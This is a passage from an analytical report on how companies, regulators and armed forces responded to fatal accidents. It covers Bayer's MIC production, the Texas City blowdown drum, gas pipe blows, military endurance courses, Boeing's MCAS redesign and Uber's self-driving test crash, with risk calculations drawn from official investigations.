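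Production ended in stages as the business shrank. In August 2010 Bayer agreed with the EPA to stop making aldicarb, one of its two remaining MIC-based insecticides, by the end of 2014. In January 2011 it announced that it would end all production and use of MIC by mid-2012, because some of the insecticides were "no longer economically viable". It still planned to restart the modified MIC unit for a final period.

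Residents sued to stop the restart, and on 10 February a federal judge temporarily blocked it. On 2 March the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, opened an inspection, partly because the Board had recommended one. Bayer gave up the restart on 18 March. It publicly explained, in *Bayer CropScience announces decision not to resume MIC production* (2011), that delays would make it miss the 2011 growing season. Its lawyer told the judge that the open inspection was "the precipitating factor", according to a press report reproduced by CBG Network, a group that campaigns against Bayer.

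The lawsuit and the inspection therefore brought the end forward by about 15 months, after Bayer had spent the $25 million. The EPA's decisions and falling demand had already made the end likely. The National Research Council judged that neither Bayer nor the earlier owners had made a complete and systematic comparison of inherently safer processes, which remove a hazard instead of guarding against it.

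### Blowdown drums at Texas City

Refinery equipment has relief valves that open when the pressure gets too high. In older systems, they discharge into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a tall stack open to the air. Liquid is supposed to collect in the drum and drain away, while vapour leaves through the stack and disperses. If too much liquid arrives, it fills the drum and pours out of the stack. Heavy vapour can also sink to the ground before it disperses, and a spark can then ignite it.

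A flare system has a vessel large enough to hold the liquid and a stack with a flame at the top that burns the vapour high above the ground. Flares were already the most common disposal system in refineries, according to EHS Today, a trade magazine. They need careful design too, because liquid that overflows into a flare can fall as burning rain.

The oil company Amoco owned the Texas City refinery until it merged with BP, and the merged company took over the site in 1999. Between them the owners had many chances to replace the drum that later overflowed:

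- **1977:** The refinery's own safety standard prohibited new blowdown stacks. It also said that staff should connect existing drums to a closed system or a flare when they outgrew them or made major changes, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board.
- **1991:** Amoco's planners proposed eliminating drums that vented to the air, but the company did not fund the work.
- **1992:** OSHA cited the refinery for operating an unsafe blowdown drum. Amoco got the citation and fine withdrawn by relying on guidance from the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, which was less strict than Amoco's own standard.
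- **1993:** Another proposal to eliminate the drums failed to win funding.
- **1997:** Amoco replaced the corroded drum with an identical one, despite the 1977 standard.
- **1994 to 2004:** The drum's system had eight serious incidents. The stack caught fire in two of them, and in the other six it released flammable vapour that did not ignite.
- **2002:** BP engineers proposed connecting the unit to a flare, but managers dropped the idea to save money. Joining it to a flare planned for a neighbouring unit would have added about $150,000.

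On 23 March 2005 workers restarting the unit overfilled a distillation tower. The relief valves opened and sent the liquid to the drum, which overflowed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compared the release to a geyser. The vapour ignited, probably at an idling pickup truck, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All those killed were in or near work trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum.

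The eight earlier incidents may have reassured managers because nobody died in them. Like the shuttle's successful flights, though, they were weak evidence of safety. Eight releases without a death rule out, with 95% confidence, only a risk of a fatal accident above about 31% per release. The incidents were better evidence that the drum regularly released flammable material, which was reason enough to apply the refinery's own standard.

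Cost was the main obstacle to replacing the drum with a flare. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost had discouraged officials from making the change. EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy* reports that after the merger BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending at the company's refineries, and that in late 2004 its refinery executives set a 25% "challenge" for 2005.

The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, so spending $150,000 on a flare connection would have paid for itself if it had reduced the chance of the disaster by just 1 in 10,000. A safe connection would probably have cost more, since it might also have required a larger vessel, but even a $15 million flare would have needed to reduce the chance by only 1 in 100. Managers may have been unable to estimate such a small risk, and they had little reason to try because their budget covered only one year.

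After the explosion, BP pledged to eliminate all 17 blowdown drums it had been operating at its five US refineries and adopted a policy of keeping trailers out of hazardous areas. The Board asked the API to warn all refiners against such drums and asked OSHA to concentrate on them in inspections. In 2007 OSHA began a national programme of refinery inspections. By March 2025 the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations from the Texas City investigation, according to AIHA (2025), an association of occupational health specialists. That suggests a thorough response, although it does not show how many blowdown drums other companies still operate.

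### Cleaning pipes with natural gas

New gas pipes contain dirt, rust and metal fragments from welding, which could wreck a power station's turbines. In a "gas blow", workers force natural gas through the pipe at high speed to carry the debris out of an open end. The method is convenient because the gas is already on site and under pressure, but it creates a large cloud of fuel around workers and electrical equipment.

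Workers can clean pipes with compressed air, which cannot burn, instead of fuel gas. They can also use steam, water or nitrogen, or push a solid plug called a pig through the pipes. None of these methods fills the site with fuel, but high-pressure air can throw debris and nitrogen can suffocate people in enclosed spaces.

In June 2009 an explosion at a ConAgra meat plant in North Carolina killed four workers. They had been purging a pipe, using gas to push the air out of it before use. On 4 February 2010 the Board recommended urgent changes to the National Fuel Gas Code to make purging safer. John Bresland, then the Board's chairman, noted in written testimony that the explosion at Kleen Energy happened three days later.

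Workers at Kleen Energy, a power station under construction in Middletown, Connecticut, were cleaning pipes by blowing natural gas through them at about 650 pounds per square inch, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Kleen Energy Natural Gas Explosion*. That day they released about two million cubic feet of gas from open pipe ends less than 20 feet above the ground and next to the power building, according to EHS Today's *CSB Approves Urgent Recommendations to Prevent Deadly Explosions During Pipe Cleaning*. The gas ignited and killed six workers. The recommendations the Board had made three days earlier would not have applied even if they had been in force, because the fuel gas code exempted power plants.

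The U.S. Chemical Safety Board then surveyed the industry. In its *Pipe Cleaning Practices that Led to Kleen Energy Explosion Are Common*, investigator Dan Tillema said the survey confirmed that safe alternatives were readily available, but that "a disturbing number of companies" still cleaned pipes with natural gas. Companies expected to complete more than 120 new gas power plants over the next five years, so builders would have to choose a cleaning method many more times.

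The bodies that could have ended gas blows responded differently:

- **Connecticut** banned the practice in 2010. The ban applied only within the state.
- **OSHA** had no standard that specifically prohibited such releases, as the U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed out when it asked for one in June 2010. OSHA proposed $16.6 million in penalties against companies at Kleen Energy that August, but did not write the rule. In 2013 the Board voted that OSHA's response was unacceptable.
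- **The National Fire Protection Association**, a private body that writes fire safety codes, voted in February 2010 to pursue the changes on purging, according to ISHN. In 2011 it issued a separate standard that prohibited cleaning pipes with flammable gas. Such a standard is binding only where a government or a contract adopts it.
- **ASME**, an engineering society that publishes the main code for power station pipes, received a request to require safer methods in its 2012 edition. Some argued that the gas blow at Kleen Energy had simply been done badly.
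- **Turbine makers** were in a strong position to influence builders, because they specify how clean the gas pipes must be. The Board wanted them to give their customers guidance on safer methods.

Higher vents, a cleared site and strict control of sparks would have reduced the danger at Kleen Energy, so the argument that the workers did the job badly has some merit. But each precaution depends on a contractor getting it right every time, while compressed air does not burn. Compressed air could also clean the pipes at modest cost, so there was little reason to accept even a small risk.

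### Withdrawal at one site and across an industry

The owner of a site can withdraw a practice there without anyone else's agreement. Bayer could end bulk storage of MIC in the United States on its own, because Institute was the only American plant that still stored it that way. But Bayer planned to keep making one insecticide from methomyl bought from other producers, so some of the hazard would move to their plants if they used MIC.

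BP could remove only its own blowdown drums, so industry-wide guidance mattered more. Such guidance could end a practice or help it continue. In 1992, the API's guidance helped Amoco keep a drum that Amoco's own safety standard discouraged. A weak industry standard can therefore undermine a company's stricter rule when managers are looking for savings.

Gas blows were harder to withdraw because builders use them to clean a power station's pipes only once, during construction. A refinery keeps the same managers and equipment for years and can build up a record of near misses, as Texas City did. A team of contractors breaks up when the power station is finished, and the next project may employ people who have never seen a gas blow go wrong. A code or a supplier's instructions can reach the next team, but one company's decision may not.

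In all three cases, having a substitute was not enough to end the practice. At Institute, the alternatives would have meant rebuilding a plant for ageing products and perhaps losing sales while the EPA reviewed them, so cost plausibly explains the delay. Cost is a weaker explanation for the delay in ending gas blows, since many companies already used safer methods. That delay probably had more to do with habit and the lack of any rule forcing builders to reconsider.

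Companies also have a reason to undervalue safety even when they calculate carefully, because some of the losses from an accident fall on other people. In an example from the National Research Council, an accident that would cost a company $50 million and has a 3% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $1.5 million a year, so halving the risk is worth up to $750,000 a year to the company. If neighbours would lose another $150 million that they could not recover, halving the risk would be worth $3 million a year to the company and its neighbours together. A company that considered only its own losses would reject any measure that cost between $750,000 and $3 million a year. Lawsuits, fines and bans can make companies take account of their neighbours' losses, and at Institute residents and regulators had to apply that pressure for years.

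## Military endurance courses after deaths, 1995 to the present

Power station builders lose little by giving up gas blows, but armed forces find it harder to change an endurance course because they want the candidates to be exhausted. Servicemen died at US Army Ranger School in 1995, on a British special forces selection march in 2013 and after a week of US Navy SEAL training in 2022. In each case the service added safeguards and kept the exhausting training, although the British Army stopped training for some of its reservists in 2016.

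### What an exhausting course can show

Ranger School sends students through forest, mountains and swamp for two months with little food or sleep. The audit office of the US Congress, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), wrote in *Army Ranger Training* (1997) that these stresses are "intended to approach those found in combat". Such a course can teach people to lead when tired and hungry. It can also show instructors who keeps going, which is the main purpose of special forces selection.

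Some evidence suggests that hard courses measure a real quality. Bartone, Roland, Picano and Williams (2008), in *Psychological Hardiness Predicts Success in US Army Special Forces Candidates*, studied 1,138 candidates and found that those who finished had scored higher on a questionnaire about commitment, control and openness to challenge. But finishing the course is not the same as fighting well. To test whether graduates fight better, a service would have to compare them with candidates who failed, who never join the unit.

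Suppose 30 of every 100 candidates would do well in the unit, and the course passes half of those 30 and a tenth of the other 70. It passes 22 people, and 15 of them (68%) do well. If the unit chose 22 candidates at random, about 30% would do well. The course would be very useful, but a commander who saw only the graduates could not work out how useful, because nobody would know how the other 78 would have performed.

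A course that selects well may still contain dangers that don't help it to select. A long march with a heavy pack tests stamina, navigation and determination. On a very hot day it also tests whether the candidate's body has adapted to heat, which depends largely on recent training.

### Ranger School's swamp, 1995

In February 1995 Ranger students in Florida were to paddle down the Yellow River and then cross about a kilometre of swamp on foot. Heavy rain upriver had raised the water, but the instructors were largely unaware of it. At the planned landing place the water was too deep for anyone to leave the boats. One platoon gave up the swamp crossing and had no casualties. The other two went further downriver, landed at a place nobody had checked and waded into water that reached some students' necks. Four students died of hypothermia.

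Major General John Hendrix, the commander of Fort Benning, where the school is based, said the students had spent four to five hours in chest-deep water at 50 to 59°F (10 to 15°C). The Virginian-Pilot reported that March that the army already had a limit of three hours in waist-deep water at 55°F, so following the rule would have got them out earlier. The army announced it would discipline nine instructors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Army to Discipline 9 in 4 Trainee Deaths*.

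By 1995 the course had also lost some of its safeguards. After two students died of hypothermia at the Florida camp in 1977, investigators recommended keeping fuel there for rescue helicopters. In 1995 the lack of a refuelling truck, together with bad weather, delayed the second evacuation flight by more than two hours. Until at least 1991 platoons could not choose their own route through the swamp, but nobody had made that rule permanent. GAO found that by the time of the accident 42% of the camp's instructors had arrived within the past year, and the camp had 8 of the 25 officers it needed.

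After the accident, the army cut the time students could spend in waist-deep water at 55 to 64°F from 3–7 hours to 2–3.5 hours. The table gives the limits in the army's medical guidance, as reproduced in *Evaluation of Immersion Time Limits for Risk of Hypothermia* (O'Brien, Yurkevicius, Shaw and colleagues, 2020).

| Water temperature | Knee-deep | Waist-deep | Waist-deep in rain | Neck-deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
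| 50–54°F (10–12°C) | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| 55–59°F (13–15°C) | 7 hours | 2 hours | 1.5 hours | 5 minutes |
| 60–64°F (16–18°C) | 8 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.5 hours | 10 minutes |
| 65–69°F (18–21°C) | 12 hours | 6 hours | 5 hours | 10 minutes |

Ranger School is stricter in the coldest of these bands, where it allows one hour at waist depth. It also uses the air temperature to set the limit when the air is colder than the water. Army physiologists calculated the limits with a model of heat loss, which estimates how long a lean, underfed person walking with a 35 kg load takes to cool from 37°C to 35.5°C, half a degree above the start of hypothermia. The same revision relaxed the limits for water at 40 to 49°F.

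By January 1997 the school had carried out 38 of the army's 41 corrective actions. It set fixed routes through the swamp, installed depth markers and required instructors to walk the route on the morning of each exercise. It obtained new rescue helicopters and its own medics, marked weak swimmers' headgear and raised students' food from one and a half meals a day to two. Students still trained in the swamp, crossed rivers, and went hungry and short of sleep. "We haven't made it less tough," said Colonel Galen Jackman, the school's commander, in the Los Angeles Times' *In Wake of Deaths, Army to Revise Training*. Hypothermia had caused 7 of the 56 student deaths since 1952, so even perfect limits on immersion would have addressed only one death in eight.

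### How the Ranger safeguards lasted

GAO's *Army Ranger Training* (1999) reported that four years after the deaths the main changes were still in place, had been written into the school's standing procedures and seemed to work. However, official inspections covered general matters such as paperwork and did not establish whether instructors were following the key safety rules. Congress had required the army to fill at least 90% of the school's officer posts. In November 1998 it had filled 80%, although the number of officers had risen from 38 at the time of the accident to 59.

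In 2019, O'Brien's team made a better check by asking students to swallow capsules that transmitted their body temperature. That winter, the safeguards led staff to cancel both swamp marches for the December class because the water was high, and one for the February class because low cloud would have hindered rescue helicopters. Of the 57 students whose temperatures the team recorded in the water, four cooled below 35°C during the swamp marches, all during or after a river crossing that soaked them to the neck.

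Two of the four students had body temperatures below 35°C for more than 100 minutes during an evening march in 42°F (6°C) air. The march was shorter than the army's time limit for that water temperature. The limits assume the upper body stays dry, so they underestimate the danger when a student has crossed a river and the air is cold. O'Brien and colleagues judged the school's precautions appropriate overall but recommended more guidance on wet clothing. The army had used these limits for more than 20 years before anyone tested them on Ranger students in the water.

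In August 1995 the army said it was dropping night water training. By 2019 the second swamp march of the exercise usually began after eight in the evening, which in winter is after dark. If the 1995 announcement covered swamp marches, the army had since brought night marches back, but it may have meant something narrower.

In March 2021 Corporal James Requenez drowned on a river crossing in the Florida phase. Before the exercise, instructors had asked who the weak swimmers were, and he had raised his hand. Witnesses said an instructor told him that he should have been identified in the first phase, in Georgia, where he had passed the water test. He therefore did not get the extra precautions, including a ban on carrying special equipment that would have stopped him taking a machine gun across the rope, according to Army Times' *Soldier tried to identify as a ‘weak swimmer’*. The 1995 safeguard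 still existed, but the rules for applying it excluded him although he had asked for it. The army removed the investigators' three recommendations from the copy it released, so outsiders cannot check whether it followed them.

The school also tries to preserve the memory of the 1995 deaths. On a memorial march described in the U.S. Army's *Rangers honor fallen students with memorial swamp expedition*, a civilian training specialist who had been an instructor on the night of the accident told students and instructors what had happened at each stage of the route. Civilians who stay for decades can pass on knowledge that would otherwise be lost when officers move, usually every two years.

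### The Brecon Beacons march, 2013

On 13 July 2013, 78 candidates for British specialist units set out on a timed march across the Brecon Beacons, a range of hills in Wales, each walking alone with a heavy pack. By noon parts of the hills had reached 31°C. Walking uphill with a load generates a lot of heat, which the body loses mainly by sweating. If it can't lose heat fast enough, its temperature keeps rising, and a determined person may keep walking until they collapse. Lance Corporals Craig Roberts and Edward Maher died that day, and Corporal James Dunsby died in hospital on 30 July. All three were reservists.

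The organisers did not recognise the danger and had no means of measuring the temperature. Two candidates dropped out with heat illness. These near misses gave the organisers a reason to stop, but they did not expect more cases. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the deaths of 3 soldiers in the Brecon Beacons* reports that several candidates later stopped moving and the staff did not notice until another candidate found one of them.

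All 11 casualties were among the 37 reservists, although 41 regular soldiers also took part. If everyone had faced the same risk, the chance of that would have been about 1 in 9,000. The inquiry panel attributed the difference to the reservists having less time to train, a less gradual build-up and less experience of adapting to conditions. Results going back to 2011 showed reservists doing worse, but nobody in command had noticed. The march was therefore a poor way to compare candidates on a hot day, because the results partly depended on how well the army had prepared them.

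The units had run exercises of this kind in the Brecon Beacons since the 1950s, and had always run this march outside the forces' own heat policy. The panel found that the units had not used information from earlier training deaths, partly because they were busy with operations and regarded routine training as low risk. It cited Vaughan's study of Challenger, and the march is a clear case of the normalisation of deviance. The panel also found that the march had acquired a "cultural significance" for the organisation and those who completed it. Nobody had defined the reserve units' role since the end of the Cold War, or asked whether their candidates still needed the march.

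The panel made 114 recommendations, some of them repeated for different commands. It wanted heat limits that planners could apply directly to endurance marches, a more gradual build-up for reservists and a swimming test before any march. It also wanted the army to base the reserve units' role on operational needs.

The panel reviewed the training in the first half of 2016. It found that safety had improved significantly in the regular units, where the army had modified selection, and judged their remaining risks as low as was reasonably practicable. In the reserve units it still found unsafe practices, almost three years after the deaths. The Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal regulator, issued an urgent warning, and the army immediately suspended selection for reservists.

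The panel argued that removing all the risk from regular units' training would only move it to operations, where failure would become more likely. It did not think this argument clearly justified the same risk for reservists, so it treated the two groups differently. This is close to the reasoning behind the break-even test.

### Joshua Hoole and the 135 deaths

The House of Commons Defence Committee began its inquiry into training safety two years after the march. The committee counted 135 deaths in training and exercises between January 2000 and 20 February 2016. The dead were 115 regulars and 20 reservists, and only 13 were still in basic training. Injuries caused 100 of the deaths and disease caused 25. The other 10 were unexplained or still under investigation.

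The government replied that these deaths should be seen in the context of the "tens of thousands" of personnel who had trained in the same period. A count of deaths does need a denominator, but this one was too vague to help. Even if it meant 90,000 people, 135 deaths would be about 1 in 670, which is not reassuring. A better denominator is the average strength of the regular forces, which was roughly 180,000. By that measure, the 115 regular deaths were about one a year for every 25,000 people. But that average includes office staff as well as commandos, so it is a poor guide to the risk of selection courses, such as the one on the Brecon Beacons where 3 of 78 candidates died as a result of a single day.

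The government also told MPs in June 2016 that the Defence Safety Authority had twice reminded commanders over the previous year to apply the forces' policy on heat and cold injuries. Joint Forces Command, then responsible for special forces, had asked its units to confirm that they had the right risk assessments, and all of them confirmed this, according to the reply published by the House of Commons Defence Committee. This kind of written confirmation has the same weakness as the inspections at Ranger School.

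On 19 July 2016, less than four weeks after the government sent that reply, Corporal Joshua Hoole, a 26-year-old infantryman in The Rifles, collapsed and died near Brecon during an annual fitness test. The test was an eight-mile march with a pack. The organisers had moved the start to early morning because hot weather was forecast, but 18 of the 41 soldiers who set out did not finish. At the inquest in 2019 the coroner, Louise Hunt, who had also examined the 2013 deaths, found that heat and exertion had contributed to a fatal disturbance of his heart rhythm. She criticised the army for not stopping the march when soldiers began to show signs of heat illness and for failing to train staff properly in the heat policy.

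Hoole's death shows that the lesson had not spread far through the army. It does not show that the changes to special forces selection failed, because he was doing a routine test in another part of the army. The 2013 panel had suspected that ignorance of heat illness was not confined to the units it investigated. The argument about exceptional tasks is also harder to apply to an ordinary fitness test. The test did not need to be dangerous, and the organisers could have run it on another day.

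### Hell Week after Kyle Mullen

Hell Week comes early in the selection course for the SEALs, the US Navy's special forces. It keeps candidates moving for about five and a half days, much of the time in cold surf, with around four hours' sleep in total. About 210 men started in Kyle Mullen's class in early 2022, and about one in ten finished the week, including Mullen, a 24-year-old former college football player. He had been coughing up fluid and had needed oxygen, but he passed a final medical check on 4 February and died of pneumonia a few hours later. By then the medical staff had left, and the sailors watching over the candidates had no medical training.

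A Navy investigation published that October concluded that Mullen had died in the line of duty and not through misconduct. A wider review by the Navy's training command, published in May 2023, found that medical care on the course was badly organised and put candidates at serious risk. It also found that some instructors had pushed candidates harder because they believed the new generation was mentally weaker, and that more candidates had dropped out as a result. The instructors may have taken the rising dropout rate as proof of their belief, although their own conduct was contributing to it.

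The Navy changed the course without shortening it. It expanded heart screening before training and required medical staff to monitor candidates for at least 24 hours after Hell Week. It also began testing candidates for performance-enhancing drugs. Investigators had found such drugs among Mullen's belongings but did not list them as a cause of death. In November 2023 the Navy extended random testing to its special warfare units. Testing protects candidates' health and also makes selection more reliable, because instructors learn less about candidates who pass with the help of steroids.

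In February 2025 the Defense Department's inspector general reported another hazard: sewage often pollutes the water where SEAL candidates train, near the Mexican border. Between January 2019 and May 2023 doctors diagnosed 1,168 cases of acute stomach and bowel illness among candidates, and the training centre had not consistently kept them out of the water when bacteria exceeded safe levels. Cold water may test candidates' determination, but exposure to sewage seems to serve no such purpose. The Navy could avoid it by moving or postponing some of the training.

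### Preparing for war or protecting a tradition

Armed forces can defend most of the practices they kept. War involves cold, heat, hunger and fatigue, and a soldier who first experiences them in battle endangers others. The Defence Committee accepted that specialist units need harder training because the country asks them to do "exceptional things", but it wanted stricter risk assessments in return. The government agreed that safety guidance should never weaken training so far that it undermined the forces' effectiveness. It also pointed out that a fall in accidents can mean units are training less or have become too cautious.

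Some of the changes support this reading. Staff at Ranger School cancelled swamp marches in 2019, which they would have been reluctant to do if they valued the swamp chiefly as a ritual. The school also changed its entry test in April 2025, though no death forced it to, replacing push-ups and sit-ups with a timed circuit of runs, lifts, carries and crawling that is closer to the work soldiers do in combat.

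The British reserve units kept a march after its purpose had become unclear, and it took three deaths and an outside panel to make anyone question it. The people who decide whether to keep a course have usually passed it themselves, which may affect their judgement. *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (Aronson and Mills, 1959) reports that college women who took an embarrassing test to join a discussion group rated a deliberately dull discussion more highly than women who took a mild test or none. The laboratory test was much milder than Hell Week, but officers who suffered for a badge may similarly overrate the value of that suffering.

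The courses also reward people for hiding weakness, which makes the tradition more dangerous. Requenez did not press his request, and a fellow student said he had not wanted to repeat the water test. Mullen finished Hell Week while seriously ill. A course that selects people who refuse to stop cannot rely on them to say when they are in danger, so instructors and medics must be willing to stop them.

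Political support for harsh training can also change without new evidence. In September 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, told senior officers that drill sergeants could again overturn bunks and put their hands on recruits, powers that the Marine Corps had tried to curb after Ribbon Creek.

Both explanations can be true of the same course. The evidence for tradition is strongest where a service kept a hazard that had little to do with the job, as with the reservists' march. For regular special forces, the case for severe hardship is plausible, but the services have not shown how much of the danger they need. Ranger School could test this with little effort, because students in the December class missed both swamp marches, while other classes waded through cold water at night. The army could compare how graduates of these classes later performed as leaders to learn whether the swamp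 marches make any difference.

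## Automated aircraft and cars after fatal crashes, 2018 to the present

Boeing and the ride-hailing company Uber relied on pilots and test drivers to correct an automated system's mistakes within seconds, much as the endurance courses relied on exhausted students to say when they were in danger. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Boeing repaired the 737 MAX and still sells it, while Uber and GM have given up building driverless taxis.

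### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737 and mounted them higher and further forward. Near a stall, the engines made the control column easier to pull than US rules allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.

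MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. The FAA (2020) described in its review how a single fault could lead to a dive:

1. The sensor fails and gives a high angle although the aircraft is climbing normally.
2. MCAS tilts the stabiliser by a set amount, and the nose drops.
3. The pilot presses a switch on the control column to tilt the stabiliser back, then releases it.
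4. Releasing the switch resets MCAS. Five seconds later the sensor still gives a high angle, so MCAS tilts the stabiliser again.
5. Each command adds to the last, wherever the stabiliser already is. After several rounds the pilot can no longer raise the nose by pulling on the column.

Pilots could stop the cycle by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor, but first they had to recognise the problem among several other warnings. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

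On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A repair shop had miscalibrated one of the aircraft's sensors. Another Lion Air crew had encountered the same fault on that aircraft the evening before and landed safely.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. The order was an interim measure while Boeing rewrote the software, and it did not mention MCAS, according to Aerospace America (2019). A Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that the rewrite might take about six weeks.

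On 3 December FAA staff estimated how many crashes and deaths would follow if Boeing never fixed MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, is the main account of their calculation. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, a 30-year life and one crew in 100 failing to respond properly to a false MCAS command. It also assumed that a crash would kill everyone on board and five people on the ground for every 100 in the aircraft. On these assumptions, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes, about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths.

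If one crew in 100 failed, 15 crashes would imply about 1,500 false MCAS commands over the life of the fleet. The crash estimate rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, so it would be 150 if one crew in 10 failed.

The one-in-100 figure had little support. By December the fault had occurred on two known flights and one had crashed, which would happen only about one time in 50 if 99% of crews coped. Two flights are a tiny sample, though, and the FAA was studying the fault only because one of them had crashed. Later crews would also have the new procedure. But Boeing also had evidence from 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expects pilots to react to a runaway stabiliser in four seconds. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the result with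 the FAA. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, said that the FAA had assumed crews would react within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019).

The FAA expected the new software by July 2019, and its estimate implies a much lower risk over so short a time. Spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, 15 crashes come to about one every 9,600 aircraft-years. The fleet was much smaller then and would have flown roughly 230 aircraft-years between December and July, so the chance of a crash before the repair was a little over 2%. If one crew in 10 failed, it would have been about 20%. The case for letting the aircraft fly therefore depended heavily on the crew failure rate, the least certain number in the calculation.

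It is unclear whether anybody senior reasoned this way. The FAA did not tell the committee who had known of the estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the estimate's details.

### Why it took a second crash

Bahrami told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system". In February 2019, according to the committee, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to the committee's leaders as a "one-off". A draft FAA review that month found no breach of the rules by Boeing. The Columbian reported that a later inquiry by the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA's engineers had not fully understood MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes.

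On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By 12 March regulators in China, Britain, Australia and several other countries had grounded the MAX. The FAA said that evening that it had "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The next day Boeing showed FAA officials the two flight paths overlaid. Wreckage also showed that the Ethiopian aircraft's flaps had been retracted, so MCAS could have been active. The FAA grounded the fleet that afternoon.

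The inspector general concluded that officials had been waiting for better data and had not overruled a recommendation from their own staff, according to AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*. HSToday reported that he also found the FAA's steps after the crashes broadly followed its own risk assessment process. That process required proof that grounding was needed, whereas the foreign regulators acted before they knew the cause.

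Repeated accidents are a weak predictor in the research on airlines, but the second crash mattered here because it tested the FAA's interim instructions for pilots. The Lion Air crash could be blamed on a badly repaired sensor and a confused crew. The Ethiopian crash happened four months after the FAA had issued those instructions to the world's airlines.

The FAA acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew out of a 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, over Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded 171 aircraft within hours, probably partly because of its experience in 2019. The decision was also easier because nobody could expect pilots to compensate for a missing panel, and inspectors could check and clear each aircraft within weeks.

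### The redesign of MCAS

Boeing kept MCAS because without it the MAX would not have met the rule on how the control column feels. The company made three main changes to the system. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once each time the angle rises too high. It also stops before the stabiliser has moved too far for the pilot to control the aircraft with the column alone.

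The FAA also required Boeing to separate some wiring and airlines to give pilots special training. The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, and the European regulator set its own conditions for the aircraft's return in January 2021 (EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021)). In the terms used for other practices, the grounding was a suspension and Boeing's change to MCAS was a modification.

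Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the redesign. This undermines confidence in the tests, but the aircraft's safety now depends less on their results, because the FAA decided that safe flight after a stabiliser fault must not depend on how quickly the crew responded. The earlier design had assumed a quick response, and that assumption had failed twice.

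Boeing still builds the MAX, and in October 2025 the FAA let it raise output from 38 to 42 aircraft a month, easing a limit imposed after the Portland accident. The inspector general has asked the FAA to warn pilots about an engine part that can let smoke into the cockpit, according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. A permanent repair will take time to reach every aircraft, so until then airlines must again rely partly on pilots.

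### Uber's test cars in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Uber had not programmed the software to expect pedestrians away from crossings, so it classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. By the time it identified the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, only harder braking than Uber's design allowed could have prevented the collision. The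 car then sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber had removed two safeguards that might have prevented the death. Until autumn 2017 each car carried a second person, who recorded the software's errors on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and had the driver record the errors as well, which allowed it to run more cars. It had also arranged for Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under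 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

| Safeguard | At the time of the crash | When testing restarted |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One | Two |
| Volvo's warning and braking | Off while Uber's software drove | On |
| Uber's emergency braking | Only if it could prevent the crash | Also used to soften a crash |
| Checks on operators' attention | Occasional review of video | Monitoring in real time |
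| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

Uber had warnings that its remaining safeguard, the operator, was unreliable. It seldom reviewed the cars' video, yet between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It fired nine and retrained nine. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks. The division that ran the tests had more than 1,000 staff but no dedicated safety manager.

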